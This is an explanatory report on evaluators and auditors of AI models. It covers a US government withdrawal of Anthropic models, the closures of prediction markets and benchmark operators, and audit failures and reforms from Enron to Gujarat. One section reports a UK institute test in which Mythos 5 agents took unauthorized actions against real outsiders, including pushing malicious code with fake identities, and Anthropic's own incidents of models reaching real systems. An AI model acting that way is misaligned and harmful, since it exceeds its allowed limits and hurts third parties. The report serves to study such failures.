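The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the government's technical experts were less worried about the original safeguards than the officials who had withdrawn the models. Lutnick described the result more broadly,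 saying the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as reported by Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A company can't test for that alignment the way it can test a filter unless somebody defines those interests.

The episode could look like retaliation, because earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the government never published the order or explained why it singled out Anthropic.

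But the administration soon intervened with a competitor as well. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it couldn't launch the model broadly until officials approved in July. This makes a grudge against Anthropic a less convincing explanation, though it doesn't rule it out.

An official can also be too strict without any political motive. Officials who allowed a model that later helped cripple a power grid could lose their jobs. They would face much less blame for withdrawing a safe model, because most of the harm would fall on the developer and its customers. A paid auditor, by contrast, often has an incentive to be too lenient.

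### Licensing without a license law

Adam Conner (2026), who works on technology policy at a liberal think tank, called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. He made the case at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that no developer can treat a government request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and his main example is OpenAI's delayed launch. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same power to delay a competitor of a company he had invested in.

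Conner sees the withdrawal as a stark contradiction of the executive order. The legal conflict is less clear, because the order says only that its own section on frontier models doesn't authorize licensing. The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to obtain a license under a separate law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export control experts told Reuters that the department might have lacked the authority to do this, because companies usually provide AI models through remote access, which the export regulations don't cover.

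Another analysis in Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no legal basis. But even a quick lawsuit can take weeks, and a developer loses customers every day its model is offline. Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework, for which the government claimed exemptions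 covering classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations.

There are good reasons to hide test questions that would show an attacker what a model can do, but they don't justify hiding every rule. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the government is reviewing them. Without a published rule, outsiders can't tell whether the government applied the same criteria to every company. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute, which was one of the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before launch, could lose early access to American models.

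Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Conner similarly wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. A developer could then challenge the evidence, and officials would have to defend their decision to someone outside the administration. A public evaluator would keep its main advantage, the power to stop a dangerous release, but that power would be harder to abuse.

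### The UK institute's test goes wrong

Government evaluators can also make technical mistakes. In late July 2026, the UK institute was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test AI models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

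In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber filters, as evaluators often do to measure a model's full abilities. It acknowledged several weaknesses in how it had run the test:

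- It gave the agents open internet access. It had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The unauthorized activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 28 July.
- An error in the instructions led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its intended limits.
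- It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought such an instruction necessary.

These errors don't fully explain what happened, since some agents broke the limits even when they had correct instructions. The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alarm. It published its account a week later, on 4 August, and promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

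Private evaluation had gone wrong in a similar way. Five days before the institute's report, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the incidents to a mistake in a test environment run by an outside company. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. The UK agents had internet access by design, so the mistakes differed, but in both cases the testers failed to contain the model.

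Anthropic and the UK institute both asked METR for an outside review. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. When the UK institute published its report, it was still working out the scope of METR's review.

AISI and Anthropic also investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. By the end of August, Anthropic was analyzing AISI's incident alongside its own three. On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up on why the model had pursued the attack on the software project. It helps that both are examining the same incident, because Anthropic has a reason to blame the test and AISI has a reason to blame the model.

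The institute could not have kept the whole incident secret, because the malicious code was on a public website and the institute had to warn the people affected. But outsiders would probably never have learned about the faulty instructions or the outdated judgment about internet access. Disclosing them gave readers a reason to trust the institute's honesty, but also showed that its technical work was weaker than they might have assumed. The disclosure can also help other evaluators avoid the same mistakes. The US government has published no comparable account of its June decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped a real danger or withdrew two models unnecessarily.

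## What happens when an operator is sold, goes bankrupt or closes?

A government evaluator's office and files usually remain even if a new minister changes its mission, but a private operator can close or be acquired by one of the companies it judges. The people who relied on it then need to know what has stopped, what they can get back and who holds the records.

### A prize loses its funder

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that depended on the fortune of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 23 September 2022, it announced a contest for arguments that would change its beliefs about AI, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022). The fund thought there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control of AI, assuming somebody developed artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human workers)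 by 2070. An entrant would win $500,000 for moving that estimate below 7% or above 35%, or $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%.

The fund itself would decide whether it had changed its mind. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prize, acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. The fund therefore planned to have an outside company select a second panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000.

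This was an unusually strong safeguard against biased judging, but it didn't protect against the money running out. The terms didn't require the fund to set the prize money aside. They also made the fund's decisions final and ruled out liability for any kind of damages.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, about six weeks before the contest's deadline. The fund's team resigned, and Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note that payment now seemed very unlikely. Entrants probably had no realistic claim either, because the fund had not yet awarded them anything they could demand as a debt.

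People who had already received grants from the fund worried that they might have to return money they had already spent, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's administrators sue to recover some payments from the two years before the bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy, another large funder of work on AI risk, invited emergency applications from the fund's grantees, according to Longterm Wiki.

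Open Philanthropy also started a replacement for the prize, which it described as a new contest with different judges, not a continuation of the old one (Open Philanthropy, 2022).

| | Future Fund prize | Open Philanthropy contest |
|---|---|---|
| Largest prize for one entry | $1.5 million | $50,000 |
| Total prize money | At least $195,000, across at least six prizes, and potentially millions | $225,000, across six prizes |
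| Eligible work | Published after the announcement | First posted on or after 23 September 2022 |
| Deadline | 23 December 2022 | 31 May 2023 |
| Result | The fund's team resigned before the deadline | 135 submissions and six winners |

EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) set the eligibility date as the day the Future Fund had announced its prize, so people who had already written an entry could submit it to the new contest. Open Philanthropy offered slightly more than the minimum the Future Fund had promised, but the largest prizes, which had presumably attracted most entrants, were gone. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions, so the prize money came to about $1,700 per submission.

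The arguments are still available because the Future Fund had wanted entrants to publish them. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* still lists several, including Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case". Readers never learned which, if any, would have changed the fund's views.

### Intrade's missing money

Intrade, a prediction market in Dublin that held its customers' deposits, stopped trading on 10 March 2013. In its closing notice, which appears in Sethi's *A Prediction Market Mystery*, Intrade said it had settled every open contract at that day's fair market value but couldn't pay customers their balances until further notice. A trader who expected to win a bet later that year lost the chance to do so, and couldn't withdraw even the bet's current value.

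The company had discovered payments to a former director, John Delaney, who had died in 2011, and to other parties. According to The Irish Times' *Betting exchange plans legal action to recover $3.5 million*, Intrade's accounts showed €1.07 million paid to Delaney, and its parent company had paid him another €612,283. The remaining directors said they had too little documentation to show what the payments were for. After a month's investigation, they put the total cash shortfall in the company's and its clients' accounts at $700,000.

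Intrade asked customers with more than $1,000 to accept half their money immediately and wait for the rest. In CNNMoney's *Intrade faces liquidation* (2013), the company said it could not promise to repay everyone in full, and that it would go into liquidation if too few customers agreed by 16 April. Each customer would do best if the others agreed to wait, but if everyone refused, they might all have to share what was left after liquidation costs.

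Intrade got enough agreement to avoid that outcome. In November 2013 it announced that by the 18th it would return all the money customers had agreed to leave with it (Blackman, 2013, *Updates from Intrade*). If it kept that promise, customers who had waited got their deposits back about eight months after the closure. Repayment had depended on the company finding new funds, which it said it had done. Intrade kept its trading platform and said it was preparing a new product.

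Intrade's customers could lose access to their money without disputing any of its rulings. The usual protection is segregation, which means keeping customers' money in separate accounts that the operator can't use for its own expenses. But the safety of those accounts depends on the controls on withdrawals, and Intrade found part of its shortfall in client accounts.

Some American customers may have escaped the freeze because of an unrelated lawsuit. In November 2012 the CFTC, the American futures regulator, sued Intrade for offering Americans illegal options contracts. Intrade then told its American customers to withdraw their money by the end of December. Those who did so got their money out more than two months before the company stopped paying. Much later, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018), the case also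 led Intrade and its parent to distribute almost $250,000 to American customers. A court separately ordered the two companies to pay a $3 million penalty.

### Manifold changes the value of its currency

Manifold, a forecasting website, had promised its users much less than Intrade. Manifold's users bet with a play currency called mana, which they couldn't exchange for cash but could turn into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. When Manifold (2023) announced a $10,000 monthly limit on these donations, it said it had no legal obligation to continue the program but acknowledged "a profound informal obligation to our users".

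In April 2024, Manifold said that from 1 May it would take 1,000 mana to donate a dollar. A user with 10,000 mana could donate $100 in April but only $10 in May.

Manifold was planning to offer real cash prizes, which would turn its users' mana into a debt. A co-founder who had recently left wrote, in a reply to Henri Thunberg's post about the change, that the company had about $1.5 million in the bank and users held about $1.2 million in mana at the old rate. At the new rate, the same mana would be worth about $120,000, so Manifold could cover it and still have plenty left for salaries and other costs.

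Manifold's *Why pivot* argued that this was not a devaluation because nobody would be financially worse off. The argument had some merit, since users had bought only about $130,000 of mana, while Manifold was on course to pay more than $500,000 to charities, mostly from a grant. Most mana had therefore reached users as bonuses, subsidies or winnings from other people's free mana. But users had spent time earning it on the understanding that they could eventually donate it at the old rate.

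The co-founder called the change a terrible solution. He thought Manifold didn't need enough cash to cover every balance, because few people withdrew theirs and the company could raise more from investors, who had last valued it at $40 million. Another commenter replied that if customers panicked, the company's shares might be worthless just when it needed to sell them. The co-founder's approach could work well while withdrawals stayed low, but it would leave customers unprotected in a panic, when they most needed protection.

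In *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, Thunberg (2024) encouraged users on 23 April to donate at full value before the rate changed about a week later. Manifold lifted its monthly limit on donations and lent mana to users whose balances were tied up in bets. James Grugett, another co-founder, said inactive users could donate at the old rate until the end of the year. These concessions made the change much less harmful, although one user with $320 on the site complained that the short notice felt like a betrayal and made them more likely to donate everything.

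A $500,000 grant from the Future Fund had paid for most of the donations. Manifold had received the money before FTX collapsed, so its users could still direct it to charities, while the fund's own prize went unpaid.

Manifold kept its users' forecasting records and converted their profits to the new scale. It promised not to change the redemption rate again. A user later wrote, in *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation*, that mana's price had returned to 100 per dollar. That would not hurt existing holders, but anyone who needed more mana would pay ten times as much for it.

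### PredictIt's traders go to court

PredictIt survived an attempt to shut it down because its traders and operators had a legal claim, and a court acted on it in time. Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, launched this American market for political forecasts in 2014 to provide data for researchers. It operated without registering as an exchange, relying on a "no-action letter" in which CFTC staff said they would not recommend enforcement if the university kept to certain limits, such as a maximum of $850 per trader in any contract and 5,000 traders per contract.

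The staff had reserved the right to withdraw the letter at their discretion, and in August 2022 they did. CFTC (2022) said the university had not complied with the letter's terms, but didn't say which ones. It said traders' positions should be closed by 15 February 2023, so people who had bet on the 2024 presidential election would have to sell long before the result.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
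| September 2022 | Traders, academics and companies that run PredictIt sue the CFTC |
| 26 January 2023 | An appeals court blocks the shutdown, 20 days before the deadline |
| March 2023 | The CFTC replaces its withdrawal letter with one that gives reasons |
| 21 July 2023 | The appeals court rules, by two to one, that the withdrawal was probably unlawful |
| July 2025 | The CFTC lets a nonprofit take over PredictIt, and a trial court enters final judgment in PredictIt's favor |
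| September 2025 | The CFTC licenses PredictIt's operating company to run a regulated exchange |

Judge Duncan (2023), writing for the appeals court in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (CFTC), called the agency's unexplained withdrawal of its earlier ruling "the epitome of arbitrary and capricious action". He held that an agency must consider people's "reliance interests" before it abruptly changes course. The CFTC could change its ruling, but it had to explain the change and consider those who had acted on the old one.

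The court also let the traders themselves sue. The CFTC had argued that only Victoria University could sue, because the letter was addressed to the university, which had not joined the case. If the court had agreed, the traders' protection would have depended on whether a New Zealand university was willing to sue an American regulator.

Timing mattered because the planned closure had already distorted PredictIt's prices and led traders to withdraw money, which damaged the data for researchers. Traders who lost money in the shutdown might also never have recovered it from the CFTC, even if they later won their case, because the American government is generally immune from claims for damages.

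Other operators' customers might not do as well. Judge James Ho, who agreed with the result, wrote that he knew of no other appeals court that had treated the withdrawal of a no-action letter as a final decision open to challenge. Some had held the opposite. Judge James Graves dissented on that point. The CFTC may also have had a reasonable objection to PredictIt. In its second letter, it complained that the university had let a for-profit company, Aristotle, run the market. The court mainly faulted how the CFTC had reached its decision, and did not decide whether the university had kept to the terms.

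The dispute ended in July 2025, when the CFTC allowed the university to transfer PredictIt to a new operator, an American nonprofit called the Prediction Market Research Consortium. A board of academics would choose which contracts to list, and the nonprofit could remove a board member only for cause. The nonprofit could still pay Aristotle for the daily work. The CFTC also dropped the limit on the number of traders and raised the investment limit from $850 to $3,500.

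According to PredictIt (2025), the final judgment bars the CFTC from trying again to close the market over its current structure. The company was adding new political markets by then. Aristotle also received its own licenses for an exchange and a clearinghouse, which processes trades, after waiting since late 2021 (Bloomberg Government, *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange*, 2025).

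### When a competitor buys the operator

Scale AI stayed in business, but many of its customers no longer wanted to share information with it. The company labels data for training AI models and runs leaderboards that rank them. Its customers include competing developers, and each relied on Scale to keep its projects secret from the others, because the examples a developer orders can reveal what it wants its next model to do.

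In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, according to Fortune (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left with a few colleagues to work on Meta's most ambitious AI project. Scale said it would remain independent, and Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta's shares carried no voting rights.

Competitors were not reassured. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to cut ties and had talked to other suppliers about taking over much of the work. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. OpenAI's chief financial officer at first indicated that the company would keep working with Scale, but within about a week OpenAI was phasing the work out (Fortune, 2025).

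Non-voting shares prevent Meta from outvoting Scale's other owners, but they do little to stop information from moving between the companies. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board while working for Meta, and he already knew a great deal about Scale's business. Customers who left could keep future projects away from Scale, but its former staff still knew about past ones, and Scale kept its own business records.

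The customers left because of confidentiality concerns, so their departure is not evidence that Scale's rankings were biased. Still, the sale gave Meta a large financial interest in a company that ranks Meta's models. Arena's investors also have stakes in companies that Arena ranks, but Meta is itself one of the competitors. Someone who reads a leaderboard for free has no contract to cancel, and can only look for another ranking or check whether Scale's results agree with those of evaluators that no developer owns.

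Developers have also bought companies that make testing tools. In 2026 OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, whose software lets businesses attack their own AI applications to find security flaws. Promptfoo's main tool is open source, so a business that distrusts the new owner can keep a copy, inspect how it scores each test and modify the code. But attackers keep finding new techniques, and an old copy will miss more of them over time unless somebody outside OpenAI updates it. Businesses that use the tool to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's have the most reason to keep a copy.

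### What survived of Papers with Code

The closure of Papers with Code shows how much of a leaderboard open data can preserve. The site linked research papers to their software and listed the best published score on each benchmark, which researchers used to see what a new method had to beat. Meta bought it in 2019 and shut it down in July 2025.

CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) reports that Meta gave no notice and that 9,327 leaderboards went offline. The Papers With Code address now redirects to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CodeSOTA offers a replacement, so it has an interest in making the loss look serious, but other people's experiences support its account. In *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a Hugging Face forum post, a researcher named Arnaud asked whether some datasets were only temporarily missing and whether to upload them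 again. The only discussion Arnaud could find was a chat thread called "Killing Paperswithcode", where nobody seemed to know what would happen to the datasets.

According to Coursera, the site had published its data under a license that let anyone copy and republish it. Hugging Face's public *paperswithcode Archive* therefore still holds the evaluation tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. Researchers could recover most of the history without asking Meta, but they lost the service that kept it current. Because models improve so quickly, a list of best scores goes out of date within months.

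Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, has been rebuilding the site. In a June 2026 discussion, he explained that AI agents read new papers and generate the leaderboards, while he checks the results himself. This makes a very large task manageable but depends heavily on one person. If the agents extract 10,000 scores and get one in 50 wrong, and he catches half of the mistakes, 100 wrong scores will remain. Some may be at the top of a leaderboard, because an error that inflates a score also raises its rank.

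Open data also allows more than one successor. CodeSOTA and Hugging Face can both build on the old archive, then disagree about which new results to accept. Researchers can choose between operators, but they no longer have one list that everybody treats as the record.

Hugging Face had retired its Open LLM Leaderboard a few months before Papers with Code closed. The leaderboard ran thousands of open-weight models through the same automated tests, and developers relied on it to compare their models with others of a similar size. Hugging Face stopped accepting new models but left the old results online. The testing software is public, so anyone with enough computing power can run a new model through the same tests and compare its scores with the old ones. A voting leaderboard would be much harder to continue. If Arena closed, outsiders could recalculate its old ratings from the votes it had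 released, but to add a new model they would have to attract a crowd of voters themselves.

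## What have audit failures and reforms in other fields shown?

Outside auditors checked company accounts, medical devices and factory emissions long before they checked AI systems. Some passed clients that should have failed, and governments and researchers then tried several of the remedies that people now propose for AI.

### Three failures

In each case below, a company paid an outside firm to vouch for it, and people outside the contract relied on the result. The entries for Delve, a compliance company, are allegations that it denies.

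| | Arthur Andersen and Enron | TÜV Rheinland and PIP | Delve and its audit firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | Enron | PIP | Clients chose Delve, and nearly all of them used the same two audit firms |
| Who paid | Enron | PIP | The clients, who paid Delve |
| What evidence the auditor saw | Enron's books, but not every side agreement | Documents and the factory, on visits announced in advance | Forms and records that Delve had filled in beforehand |
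| Who exposed the problem | Journalists and investors who were betting against the stock | The French regulator, after reports of ruptured implants | An anonymous client, after a leak |

In 2000 the energy trader Enron paid Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was keeping debts off its balance sheet by placing them in partnerships, which was allowed only if the partnerships had independent investors. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later told Congress that Enron had concealed a side agreement about one partnership, but he admitted that Andersen had made its own error in judging another. In November 2001 Enron erased almost $600 million of past profits, and it filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later.

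Some people at Andersen had expected problems with Enron. Carl Bass, a member of the group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to several of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's business. A month earlier, senior partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year.

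Andersen should have easily met the honesty condition, because Enron supplied less than 1% of its revenue and the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than it could earn from Enron. But the partner who ran the Enron account had built his career on that client. The firm as a whole bore most of the loss, L, while much of the benefit of pleasing Enron went to the people making the decisions. An AI auditor with dozens of clients could have the same problem if each of its partners depended on one developer.

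Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had long since stopped auditing. Only four large accounting firms remained, which made it harder to punish another one the same way. When prosecutors caught KPMG selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled for $456 million instead of indicting the firm. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another of the four. Officials would face the same difficulty if only three firms could audit frontier AI developers and they caught one breaking the law.

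The auditor may have followed the rules in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. European law required PIP to hire a "notified body", a private firm that a government has authorized to certify medical devices, and it chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany. PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its certified design.

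TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so employees had time to hide the industrial silicone. It checked the company's quality system but never tested an implant or examined the purchasing records. A German patient who sued argued that TÜV Rheinland could have seen from the invoices how little medical gel PIP was buying. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants.

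TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A French appeals court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The EU has since closed much of this gap by requiring unannounced visits at least once every five years, along with tests of product samples.

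### The charges against Delve

Delve sold software that was meant to get companies through SOC 2 and similar security audits in days rather than months. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its clients included AI companies such as Lovable, which makes a tool for building software.

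In March 2026 an anonymous writer who worked for one of Delve's clients accused the company of faking compliance. The writer had learned of the problem from an email telling hundreds of clients that Delve had left their audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company gave clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and that it wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the client. DeepDelver also alleged that more than 99% of clients in the previous six months had gone through two audit firms, and that these firms approved whatever Delve sent them.

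The most widely repeated figure was that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Analytics Drift says they even contained the same grammatical errors. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports Delve's reply that audit reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates. This is a reasonable explanation for shared wording, and even for a shared mistake, but it doesn't address the more serious charge that Delve wrote the conclusions in advance. Settling that would require comparing the reports with the companies' actual security or examining the auditors' working papers.

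Delve also denied the rest. It said it only connected customers with independent auditors, and it compared itself to tax preparation software. According to Infinity Compliance, it stated, "We have never signed an audit report." In April its founders called the accusations a smear campaign and said a malicious actor posing as a customer had obtained the data. That may be true, but it would not make the leaked reports more accurate.

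Outsiders have established fairly little since then. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. According to Inc., Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced that they were moving to competitors, but clients might leave to protect their reputations even if the charges are false. Villpress cautioned that no independent public investigation had fully verified the claims. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, which would test the evidence if it reached trial.

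DeepDelver's account also suggests why nobody complained sooner. The writer's employer bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 for a SOC 2 audit and several extras. The employer then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it didn't have time to rewrite them. Clients wanted a certificate to close sales, so a quick, cheap one suited them. Those clients' own customers had the most reason to object, but they saw only the finished certificate.

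### A test in Gujarat

No one responsible for checking the auditors caught any of these problems. Four economists built checks on auditors into the audit system in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India, and measured the effects.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a thorough audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. Some auditors probably made up readings.

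Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
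2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover honest work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

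Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with what the plants actually released.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
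| Extra share of all readings that auditors placed within the limit, compared with back-checks | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
| Average amount by which auditors understated pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | About 0.09 standard deviations |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

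Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. It is hard to argue that the new system merely attracted better firms, because the same people, with the same training and equipment, reported differently when their incentives changed.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the reduction also came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

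The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. These plants risked the harshest penalties from an honest report. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

A companion experiment doubled government inspections at some plants from two to four a year. Inspectors cited those plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggested that an inspection was still several steps from any penalty. More checking may do little good if nobody acts on the findings.

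### Which part did the work?

Every plant in the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Auditors may have reported honestly because plants couldn't fire them, because a college might check their readings, because they had more income to lose, or because they could afford to do the work. Testing each change separately would have required many more plants.

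They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a lenient auditor would still attract more business. Back-checks have a similar weakness when plants choose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency remains valuable. And if auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

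When accuracy began to affect pay at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Duflo and colleagues thought the bonus had an effect of its own. But they hadn't randomized its timing, so they had to assume that nothing else changed at the same time.

Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks also made reports more accurate. Near the end of the experiment, audit firms reported more accurately at old-system plants if a college had recently back-checked their work at one of those plants. The firms may have realized that their work at old-system plants could be checked too.

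Gujarat later adopted much of the reform. The regulator approved it in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped pay for the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the officials can choose them. J-PAL says that plants pay a fixed price for their audits, which prevents bargaining, whereas the experiment paid for audits from a donor-funded pool. In August 2025, India's national government issued rules that also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

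The experiment lasted only two years, which gave plants and auditors little time to find ways around it. Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The national rules may also have weaknesses that the experiment avoided. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in who has authority and what the public can see.

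### The regulator that inspects auditors

The United States responded to Enron by adding checks on auditors' work, but it still let companies choose and pay their auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so an audit firm can't retaliate for a harsh report by withholding payment.

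The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, partly at random and partly because they look risky, then read the files and question the staff to check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinions. They don't redo the audits, so a deficiency in an audit doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong.

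The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits but doesn't name the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a reason to fix them, but hides the information a company choosing an auditor might want most.

Foreign companies listed on American exchanges provided a test of whether inspections improve audits. They all needed auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some countries wouldn't let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

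Sarbanes-Oxley changed many things at once, such as restricting the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients, but those changes applied to both groups, so they can't easily explain the difference. The result suggests that back-checks can help even when clients still choose the auditor, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't test.

Investors seem to have noticed an improvement too. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to surprising earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more. This is evidence of credibility rather than accuracy, though investors have a financial incentive to tell the two apart.

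Inspections lose much of their value if auditors know which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections from current and former PCAOB employees, and its staff revised some of the files beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. PIP's employees had similarly hidden silicone before an announced visit.

### The PCAOB in 2026

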